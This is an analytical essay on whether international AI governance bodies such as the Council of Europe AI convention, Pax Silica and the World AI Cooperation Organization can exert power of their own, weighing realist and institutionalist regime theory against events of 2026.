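# Whether international AI bodies can gain power from their own norms rather than from their members' capabilities

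## Regimes, norms and the two accounts of their power

International bodies on artificial intelligence are the organisations, treaties and forums through which governments try to agree on how people should build and use AI. By late 2026 they include a Council of Europe treaty, a new organisation based in Shanghai and several processes at the United Nations. None of these bodies trains large models or owns the chips and data centres needed to train them. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether bodies of this kind have power of their own or merely pass on the power of their member states.

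The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, provides a concrete case. In September 2024 it opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed but not ratified, and China was not listed. The EU has a developer of its own, the French company Mistral, but Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) places Mistral's technology behind that of its American and Chinese competitors.

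The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. A Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of the states that have ratified, would then interpret the text and monitor how those states carry it out. Suppose Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Ukraine ratify, and the Conference declares that every developer must let outsiders test a model before release. Would OpenAI, or DeepSeek in China, do anything differently?

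A government with jurisdiction over a laboratory can get it to act. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* The Conference of the Parties would have no such authority over Anthropic, so any effect of its declaration would have to come about in some other way.

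### Regimes, norms and capabilities

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the usual definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour that people express as rights and obligations, whether or not they are written into law. Rules are specific instructions, and procedures are the accepted ways of making collective choices.

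In AI, a principle might be that losing control of an AI system would harm everyone. The matching norm would be that a developer owes others a warning when its system behaves dangerously. A rule might set a three-day deadline for the warning, and a procedure would settle how states vote on shortening it to two. In Krasner's terms, shortening the deadline would be a change within the regime, while dropping the duty to warn would be a change of the regime itself, because it would remove the norm.

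Krasner follows Robert Jervis, another contributor to the same debate, in not counting the limits that the belligerents observed in the Korean War, such as leaving sanctuaries unbombed, as a regime. Those limits rested on short-term calculation, and conduct changed when the calculation did. Krasner also distinguishes a weak regime from one under direct challenge, using the protection of diplomats as his example. States that bug embassies do it secretly, which suggests that they still accept the norm. When groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, Iran challenged the norm openly. By the same reasoning, a developer that conceals an incident weakens a norm of disclosure, while one that announces that it will never disclose incidents rejects the norm.

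It is doubtful that AI has a regime in this sense. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at a summit in Barbados in late 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said protections against AI risks remain fragmented and asked states only to begin discussing a common framework for managing them. There are norms and some rules, but expectations have not converged on many of them.

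Capabilities are the resources that an actor holds apart from any institution, such as armed force, wealth, chips, data centres and laboratories. Guterres was describing power as resources when he complained at the same summit that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI. Power over outcomes is the ability to change what others do, and it doesn't follow automatically from resources. For example, the June directive came from the state with perhaps the greatest AI resources in the world, but it ended up cutting off Americans as well as the foreign nationals it was aimed at.

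Conversely, an actor with few resources may affect an outcome because it has a vote or holds the chair when others set the agenda. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call these means of influence "organizationally dependent capabilities" because they exist only through an institution.

### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance means only that conduct matches a rule, not that the rule had any effect. A laboratory that already lets outsiders test its models would comply with the Conference's imagined declaration on the first day without changing anything.

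Verification means having someone else check whether a party keeps an obligation. Enforcement means imposing a penalty, or withdrawing a benefit, after a breach. An international body can do one without the other. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, has a convention against bribing foreign officials, and Infokava's *Ukraine joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2026) describes how it works. Experts from the parties review each country, first to see whether its laws meet the standard and later to see whether cases reach court and end in penalties for companies. The OECD publishes the reviews, and the country under review cannot block them. The OECD cannot enforce the convention itself, so punishment is left to national courts.

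The heads of the largest US AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. As Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The companies may well keep their word, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether they had.

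### Coordination and collaboration problems

How much verification a rule needs depends on the problem it is meant to solve. In *Coordination and collaboration*, Arthur Stein (1982) started from the realist picture of self-interested states with no government above them, and identified two situations in which such states would still prefer to decide jointly.

In a coordination problem, each actor wants to do what the others do. For example, it hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right, but a driver who alone picks the other side will crash. Such a rule is self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense because breaking it immediately harms the actor who breaks it, even if nobody retaliates. A convention is therefore enough, and nobody needs to inspect for compliance.

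In a collaboration problem, each actor gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. A ban on watering gardens during a drought is one example. Every household prefers a full reservoir to an empty one, but each would also like to be the only one with a green lawn. Without meters or watchful neighbours, people gradually stop obeying the ban. Stein concluded that regimes for such problems are more formal because they need ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance.

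Good intentions do not solve this problem. In a made-up example, two laboratories each decide whether to hold a new model back for two months of safety tests. If both wait, each gets 3 points, and if neither waits, each gets 1. If only one waits, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory waits** | 3 | 0 |
| **Laboratory releases** | 4 | 1 |

The cells give the laboratory's own points. The laboratory gets one more point by releasing, whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both release and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

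One objection is that parties who meet repeatedly can come to cooperate out of fear of retaliation, without any formal agreement. Stein thought the conditions for this were rare in international politics. The game would have to go on indefinitely, but states can disappear. The stakes are also often so high that neither side risks cooperating first, for fear of being exploited. A company that expects one decisive lead in AI is in much the same position.

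Many AI rules involve both problems. A shared format for incident reports mostly solves a coordination problem, since everyone gains from reports that others can read. The decision to file an embarrassing report is closer to the drought example.

### The two accounts

The realist account holds that rules reflect capabilities and add little or nothing to them. Susan Strange, whose position Krasner considered in 1982 to be probably the most common in the discipline, wrote that the arrangements people call regimes are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest changes. In Kenneth Waltz's theory, states' conduct follows from the distribution of capabilities among them, and regimes can depart only slightly from that distribution. John Mearsheimer later made the best-known case against institutions. Applied to the Framework Convention, the realist account predicts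 that laboratories will change course if Washington, Beijing or a very large market wants them to, and that the Conference's declaration will have no independent effect.

Supporters of the institutional account accept much of that picture but reject its conclusion. Krasner, Keohane and Stein treat regimes as an intervening factor between power and interest on one side and conduct on the other. States create regimes for selfish reasons, but once in place the rules change what each party expects of the rest, and so what it is in each party's interest to do. Haggard and Simmons, in *Theories of international regimes*, trace the interest in regimes to a feeling that the contrast between anarchy abroad and authority at home was overdrawn. Oran Young, Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala went further than Krasner, holding that any lasting pattern of behaviour produces a corresponding regime.

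The two accounts differ most over relative gains. Krasner conceded that regimes cannot matter where each state tries to maximise the difference between its own gains and those of others, and Jervis noted that few security regimes exist for roughly that reason. If the United States and China care mainly about staying ahead of each other in AI, the institutional account can explain little about rules that would slow either of them down. It can explain much more if they also fear an accident that would hurt both.

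### The backer test

Both accounts can explain why companies follow a rule that a powerful state supports. Telling them apart requires asking whether the rule would still change conduct if its strongest backer stopped supporting it. If it would not, the body's power is borrowed, meaning that the body has influence only because a capable state or a large market backs its rules.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accepted testing before deployment and independent audits. President Macron of France has likewise argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a 2026 declaration. Such conditions might work very well, but if the companies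 stopped testing once the governments reopened their markets to everyone, the power would have come from market access rather than from the norm. The rule about which side of the road to drive on depends less on enforcement, since most drivers would follow it even without police.

The test is hard to apply because backers rarely withdraw when it would help researchers, so the answer often rests on a judgement about what would have happened if they had. Habits can also outlast support by a few years, which a realist may fairly call a delay rather than independence. And a rule can pass the test while still reflecting the preferences of whoever was strong when the parties chose it. If two states both want a common standard but prefer different ones, the stronger may get its choice, and afterwards neither has a reason to leave.

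### How an international rule reaches a company

The parties to treaties are states and sometimes organisations of states, such as the EU, so OpenAI cannot ratify the Framework Convention. Treaties usually affect companies through domestic law. The Anti-Bribery Convention, for example, requires every party to make companies, and not only individuals, liable for bribery.

The Framework Convention leaves its parties more room. It covers public bodies and private companies that work on their behalf, according to *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, a report on the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. For other private companies, each party must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can choose its method but must declare it. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database differ a good deal. Norway will apply the convention's principles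 and obligations to private actors. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The EU will act through its AI Act, which dates from June 2024, nearly two years before the EU ratified the convention.

An American developer that sells in Europe would therefore encounter the convention mainly through a law that already existed. In that case, the backer test fairly clearly attributes the power to the EU. The convention would affect the same developer even less in the United States. Portfolio notes that the law of treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but that duty falls on the US government, not the company. According to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal statute specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

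Contracts can also make international standards binding. A ministry that buys an AI system can write a standard into the purchase terms, and a supplier that ignores it then breaks the contract. Law can give a standard weight without making it compulsory. EN 18286:2026, a European standard on quality management for providers of high-risk AI, is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements on that subject, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains.

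Companies can also make promises themselves. Microsoft signed a framework cooperation agreement directly with the Council of Europe (2026), and 11 AI leaders joined 18 heads of state and government in signing the Paris Call. Such a promise can cover a developer whose home state has ratified no treaty. The consequences for a developer that breaks its promise depend on who notices the breach and cares about it.

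The bodies differ in form as well as in force. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts existing and proposed bodies into seven models, from building scientific consensus to distributing benefits, and only one of the seven has the function of enforcing standards or restrictions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Its declared aims are cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. At the end of 2026, none of the bodies or instruments listed here, including this one, has inspectors who can enter a laboratory.

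| Body or instrument | Members | Legal force | Can it inspect? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 21 signatories, including the US; only the EU has ratified; China absent | Treaty, not in force as of autumn 2026 | No; a future Conference would monitor how states carry it out | Dutch Treaty Database; Portfolio |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states; China is host and signatory | Founding agreement signed July 2026 | No such power among its declared aims | Xinhua |
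| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | UN-wide; experts sit on the panel | Reports and discussion, not binding | No | Biometric Update |
| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders | Voluntary principles | No | dpa-AFX |
| US–China AI incident channel | United States and China | Apparent political agreement | No; meant for notifying incidents | Lee and Hedlin |
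| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US President and the largest US AI companies | "Morally binding" only | No public inspection; company boards handle audits | Görgen |
| EN 18286:2026 | Open to any provider of high-risk AI in the EU | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | No; a standard has no inspectors | Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin |

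## The realist account: rules follow the capabilities of states

Realists begin with the fact that no government stands above states, so nobody can make them keep their promises. They call this condition anarchy, though Mearsheimer (1994) points out in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that the word does not imply disorder. Kenneth Waltz had built a theory on anarchy in 1979. People within a country can rely on strangers because police and courts back the rules, but states have no such backing, so each has to look after itself. Waltz concluded that periods of international politics differ mainly in which states hold the capabilities.

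Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump restated the realist premise in November 2026. The joint text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) calls state consent "of paramount importance" and says that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction". The text does not mention AI, but an international AI inspectorate would need the consent of at least two of the three. The declaration also poses a slight problem for realists, because leaders rarely warn courts that have no effect.

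### From anarchy to weak institutions

Mearsheimer argues that anarchy makes states compete only if four other assumptions hold: states have some means of hurting each other, can never be certain of each other's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. Together with anarchy, these give every state a reason to fear the others and to want more power than its rivals.

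Advanced AI fits realism's assumptions about harm and intentions fairly well. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that experts think Anthropic's Mythos models could greatly speed up sophisticated cyberattacks in the wrong hands. The same model can find software flaws for defenders or attackers, so a government learns little about a rival's plans from knowing it has such a model.

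Realists disagree about how much power states want. Mearsheimer thinks they want as much as they can get, while Waltz and Joseph Grieco think they mainly want to avoid losing ground. On either view, a state considering an agreement asks whether it will gain and who will gain more. It also worries that the other side will cheat.

Mearsheimer defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and notes that states must choose to obey the rules they made. The strongest states shape those rules to keep or enlarge their share of power, so the rules have to change when the distribution of power changes. In his account, NATO was "essentially an American tool for managing power in the face of the Soviet ...", and the balance between the two superpowers kept the peace. He therefore concludes that institutions have minimal influence on what states do.

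Mearsheimer doesn't deny that states cooperate. Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. He explains such agreements as deals that roughly reflected the distribution of power and addressed the fear of cheating. So an AI treaty between the United States and China would not alone refute him.

Susan Strange reached a similar conclusion in 1982 with a different argument. She objected that people used the word "regime" too loosely and that the word made temporary arrangements look permanent. She wanted scholars to study the bargains behind the rules, including those involving companies and markets, and complained that regime theorists paid too much attention to states. The same complaint applies to Waltz and Mearsheimer. It matters for AI because companies own the leading models, and a company's capabilities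 belong to its home state only if the state can direct the company.

### Grieco's formula for relative gains

In 1988 Grieco expressed the concern about who gains more as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from an agreement, and W is what its rival gains. The coefficient k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them, and U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If having no agreement is worth zero, the state accepts whenever U is above zero.

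Suppose that an exchange of safety research would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. The American decision then depends on k:

| k | Calculation | U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 − 0 × 2 | 3 | Accept |
| 1 | 3 − 1 × 2 | 1 | Accept |
| 1.5 | 3 − 1.5 × 2 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 3 − 2 × 2 | −1 | Refuse |

At k = 2, the United States turns down an agreement that would have left it better off, because the agreement would have helped China more. Grieco expected k to be low between allies and high between enemies, but never zero. So the United States might accept terms from Britain that it would refuse from China.

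The two states could still reach an agreement if China gave up one point to the United States. Each would then gain 4, and with no gap between them, the United States would accept at any value of k. Realists therefore expect rivals to sign only balanced agreements.

Even a balanced pause is harder to keep between states that care about their relative position. The earlier example of two laboratories deciding whether to hold back a new model shows this if the laboratories are replaced with two states for which k = 1. If both wait, the gap is zero and each still gets 3. A state that releases alone now values the result at 8 instead of 4, because it also values its lead, and the state left waiting values it at −4 instead of 0. The gain from breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it therefore rises from 1 to 5.

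The formula's main weakness is that nobody can observe k directly, so a realist can choose a value afterwards to fit whatever happened. American conduct is mixed evidence of its value. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership meant to make its members' AI supply chains less dependent on China. That same week, according to The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, reversing a decision by President Biden. A government with a very high k would be unlikely to allow those sales.

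### Who holds the chips, data centres and laboratories

Most of the leading AI laboratories are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance). In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese companies from buying chipmaking equipment and advanced chips such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* nevertheless describes some recent Chinese models as equal to ChatGPT and Claude, though this is a newspaper's judgement rather than a measurement. Smugglers have also brought some of the restricted chips into China.

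No single country controls everything that goes into a chip. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, come from the Dutch company ASML. The Straits Times reports that China mines about 70 per cent of key rare earths. In remarks quoted by Mint, Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said that one country may design a chip, another may supply the equipment for making it, and a third may ship it.

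A state does not always control the bottlenecks its companies own. ASML earns only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe and sells its extreme ultraviolet machines almost entirely to the United States and East Asia, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). In December 2026 the US Congress was preparing a bill, the MATCH Act, that would restrict ASML's sales of older machines to China and its servicing of them. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose the bill. If it passes and ASML complies, American law will determine what a Dutch company may sell to a third country.

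Data centres depend on the same supply chain because they cannot train models without chips. Europe has started to respond. ASML and the French developer Mistral, in which ASML holds about 11 per cent, are planning computing capacity in Europe for training AI models. For now, a realist would expect the United States and China to write any international rules on training, and the Netherlands to have some say over chipmaking machines but very little over models.

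### The June 2026 directive

The US order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a state can take control of a company's capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic complied that day but objected that the flaw was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

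Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A realist would broadly expect a company to resist a request but comply with a directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had concentrated on chips and tools.

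The controls lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back a few days earlier. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised the government access to models before release, information about jailbreaks and staff for joint research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also added a filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

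Foreign governments had little influence over any of this. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but its expertise gave it no power to keep the model available in Britain. India, Anthropic's second-largest market, lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

The episode is limited evidence for realism because Waltz's theory concerns relations between states, which have no government over them. The US government has authority over Anthropic, so the directive mainly shows that domestic authority works. Even so, a state does not always get what it wants from its companies. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. The directive is relevant to the international question because it left foreign users dependent on a US government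 decision that no international body could review.

Realism explains Europe's conduct afterwards a little too easily. In December, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies and that Europe should invest where dependency was most dangerous. Eight large European companies pledged joint projects in response to that competition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Realists call this balancing, or building strength against a stronger power. But on 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, the Commission had signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Realists call joining the stronger side bandwagoning. Since realism can explain either choice,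 realists need to specify in advance when they expect each one.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is one recent example in AI of Mearsheimer's claim that strong states build institutions around their own interests. It began with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts its membership after the June 2026 summit at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented it as part of winning the AI race and making American-led systems "the global default".

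On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine Pax Silica partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

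Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the official text, which mostly sets out shared understandings. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to economic security. They resolve to set up working groups, with five proposed, on subjects from innovation policy to the security of "super intelligence", which has been the US government's official name for AI since Trump issued an executive order. They also reaffirm cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves enforcement to each government. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies. According to the Financial Times, the signatories also plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection.

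A joint list of restricted goods might matter more than the rest. Suppose Japan and South Korea both make a component that China wants. If only Japan restricts it, Japanese firms lose the sale and China buys from South Korea. A common list lets each government see that the other is giving up sales too. The United States could press each partner separately, but it evidently saw some use in an agreed text. Bean defends Pax Silica but reports critics' complaints that it is non-binding and US-centric and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

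China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding states. Its declared aims include no power to inspect laboratories or punish members, so it will presumably depend on what China can offer, such as models, training or computing capacity, and on how much the other members come to value belonging. A realist would expect what China offers to matter far more.

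The two powers also argue about which kind of grouping is proper. VOA reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. This appeals to a norm, but it also suits China, which the grouping excludes. If China kept WAICO open to states that use their membership to criticise Chinese developers, that would be better evidence that the norm has force.

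### The institutionalist reply

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, asked Mearsheimer why states keep funding institutions if they make so little difference. Mearsheimer had argued that American policymakers favoured institutions because they disliked realism. Keohane and Martin found such a collective delusion hard to reconcile with his own assumption that states act rationally.

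They accept most of his other premises and agree that cooperation needs a common interest. But they claim that, for a given distribution of power and interests, it still matters whether an institution exists. The effect varies with those conditions, so they don't expect an institution to prevent war between every pair of states.

International bodies influence states mainly through information. A state that knows little about a rival has to prepare for the worst, which is expensive. In a made-up example, a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building a dangerous AI system. If the rival is building one and the government is unprepared, it would lose 10 units. A crash programme of its own would prevent that loss and costs 2 units. The expected loss from doing nothing is 3, so the government starts the programme. If an international body had first published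 reliable data that reduced the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss would have been 1 and the government would have held back, although neither country's capabilities had changed.

Information can also reduce worries about relative gains. In the example with Grieco's formula, the United States refused at k = 2 because it believed China would gain 5. If a trusted body showed the true figure was 4, the result would be 3 − 2 × 1 = 1, and the United States would accept. Keohane and Martin give the example of alliances that disclose their members' military spending.

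However, the data might show that the rival is racing, in which case better information would end the cooperation. Both calculations also assume that the government believes the data, which is hard to ensure when private laboratories hold the evidence.

Keohane and Martin also argue that concern about relative gains varies widely. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that it is unlikely to impede cooperation much when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. With many states, a country that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. This is encouraging for a broad agreement on, say, sharing incident reports, but less so for one on the most capable models, where only two countries lead.

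NATO is institutionalists' best-known example of an institution that outlasted its original circumstances. In 1990 Mearsheimer wrote that without the Soviet threat the United States was likely to abandon the continent and NATO might disintegrate. He also expected the European Community to weaken. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and admitted new members, and NATO was considering admitting some too. This counts against his forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that NATO has power of its own, because the United States, which supplied much of NATO's strength, stayed in the alliance after the Soviet Union dissolved.

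The Falklands War is a more useful comparison. After Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, Britain asked other countries to impose economic sanctions. Members of the European Community did so before the United States, which waited until after war had broken out, and Japan later took only minor steps. Martin attributes much of the Community's cooperation to a bargain it made possible, which linked sanctions to members' budget contributions. Mearsheimer thought the case unimpressive because cheating had not been the main problem. Keohane and Martin answered that preventing cheating is only one of the things institutions do. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was also trying to mediate, but it suggests that a shared institution can give states something to trade that they would otherwise lack.

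They made the modest claim that institutions "sometimes matter", and acknowledged that scholars did not yet adequately understand where institutions matter most or how.

### What realists should expect from AI bodies

Keohane and Martin complained that realists make sweeping claims and add exceptions when the claims fail. For AI, some realist expectations can be stated in advance. Realists should expect AI bodies to form around the United States and China, and other states to join for chips, models or protection. They should expect rules that bind both powers to either leave their relative positions unchanged or require little of either. And if a rule starts to constrain the leading state, they should expect that state to rewrite or ignore it.

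Events up to late 2026 are mostly consistent with the realist account. In mid-November, a channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents was not yet operating, even though neither would have to give up any capability to use it. Senior officials were contacting one another directly instead, according to VOA.

It would be evidence against the realist account if the United States or China kept following a rule that slowed its own laboratories after it had moved far enough ahead to break the rule safely. It would be almost as strong evidence if Japan and South Korea kept enforcing a joint technology list after the United States had lost interest in it.

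Researchers could also compare similar countries, such as Australia and Canada. Both are rich American allies, but only Australia belongs to Pax Silica. If Australia tightened its controls on AI technology and Canada didn't, membership would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out private American pressure on Australia, because if that pressure explained the change, Pax Silica would only have passed on American power.

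Krasner allowed that regimes lag behind changes in power, so a realist can still attribute any rule that outlasts such a change to this lag. That explanation may be harder to sustain for AI than it was for trade or arms control. A developer can lose its lead within months, while treaties usually stay in force for years, so researchers may not have to wait decades to find out whether a rule survives a shift in power.

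## How votes, agendas and expertise give an international body power

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) describes how a rule might survive a shift in power. It compares four explanations of why regimes change. Three are based on economic and technological change, the overall balance of military power, and who holds the resources in a particular field, such as oil or shipping. Realists have most reason to reject the fourth, which the book calls the international organization model, because in it votes, coalitions and contacts matter separately from resources.

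Keohane and Nye used "international organization" to cover norms, institutions and networks of contacts between governments, as well as bodies with a headquarters and staff. A yearly meeting at which the same fifteen officials settle the wording of a text would count.

### From founding to drift

Like realism, the model starts from the premise that states set up a regime and that those with the most capabilities have the most say in its design. Krasner later examined how powerful states get their way when all states want a common arrangement but disagree on which one. According to *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), he identified three methods. A powerful state can decide who takes part, decide who moves first, or use threats and promises to change what the others stand to gain.

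An invented example shows why moving first matters. The United States and the EU both want a single definition of a "serious AI incident", so that developers file one report instead of two, but the United States prefers a narrow definition and the EU a broad one. Each cell lists the American points first.

| | EU uses narrow definition | EU uses broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses narrow definition** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
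| **US uses broad definition** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the United States writes the narrow definition into law and the EU believes the United States will not change its mind, the EU gets 2 points by adopting the same definition and nothing by holding out. The EU therefore adopts it, and neither side has a reason to cheat afterwards.

Suppose an international committee with a Kenyan chair had done the drafting instead. The chair writes the first text, and the delegates spend their limited time amending it. Kenya has no frontier developer, but during the chair's term it has some of the advantage that the United States had by legislating first. Kenya would lose that advantage if the committee closed, so holding the chair is an organizationally dependent capability.

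In a body of ten members with one vote each, a state with 60 per cent of the world's computing capacity has only a tenth of the votes. If a decision needs six votes, that state has to persuade five other members, and a poorer state with better diplomats may persuade them first.

Keohane and Nye argued that the original distribution of capabilities predicts a regime's actions less well over time. Even a government with superior resources finds it hard to get its way against established practice. They pointed to the UN General Assembly, where nobody could predict the resolutions by assuming that the strongest member would win.

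General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so they are a fairly easy case for the model. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, is a harder case. Technologically advanced states had the satellites, but the agency admitted every state and gave each one vote. Hasenclever and colleagues recount that these states could not completely ignore developing countries' demands for a share of the spectrum and of the slots in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

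Kai-Uwe Schrogl's study of satellite communications, which Hasenclever and colleagues summarise, found that the regime's egalitarian principles helped the weaker states unite. The dominant states had accepted those principles assuming that only the more specific norms and rules would have consequences. But Schrogl also found that the reforms would not have happened if the weaker states had not become materially stronger. The case therefore only partly supports the model, because votes and principles helped the developing countries but were not enough without greater resources.

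In the satellite case, even the strongest state needed others to accept an allocation, because two satellites on the same frequency can interfere with each other. Most questions about frontier AI don't involve this kind of dependence. For example, a company can train a model in Texas without Kenya's cooperation.

### Krasner's lags and feedback

Krasner's *Regimes and the limits of realism* (1982) approaches the same problem from the realist side, separating two versions of structural realism. The first pictures states as billiard balls and studies only their collisions. The second pictures the distribution of power and international arrangements, such as the rules of trade, as tectonic plates that can stay locked together for a long time while strain builds between them. This second version allows regimes to matter in two ways, which Krasner called lags and feedback.

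The UN Security Council has an unusually long lag between a change in power and the matching change in the regime. Britain and France have held permanent seats and vetoes since 1945, although Germany and Japan now have larger economies than either. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any of them that would lose from a change can prevent it.

Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish a regime's resilience, or staying power, from its effectiveness, which is whether members follow the rules and whether the regime achieves its purpose. Lags show resilience, but an AI body could last for decades while laboratories ignored it.

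Feedback is the effect of a regime on the power and interests that produced it. In its mildest form, the regime's rules change which actions serve a state's interests, as the institutionalists argued against Mearsheimer. A regime can also become a source of power itself, as it did for developing countries in the satellite case.

Feedback can also change who holds the resources. *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes* (Haas, 2013) reports Krasner's claim that power shifts caused by a regime's rules may realign the balance of power. For example, a UN fund might train evaluators in Kenya and pay for computing time until the country had its own testing laboratory. The laboratory would be an ordinary capability, and Kenya would keep it even if the fund closed. *Structural-Power and International Regimes* (Gwynn, 2019) similarly argues that structures reflect the capabilities of the actors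 who created them and also generate new ones.

Realists can accept that a regime lags behind changes in power, because power still decides the outcome in the end. Feedback, in which the regime changes who is powerful, is harder for them to accept, because a realist who explains the later outcome by capabilities must also explain where those capabilities came from.

International AI bodies are too new to have shown much lag or feedback. A lag can occur only after a regime has settled and power has shifted away from it, and the clearest form of feedback requires money that nobody has yet committed on a large scale.

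### Complex interdependence and frontier AI

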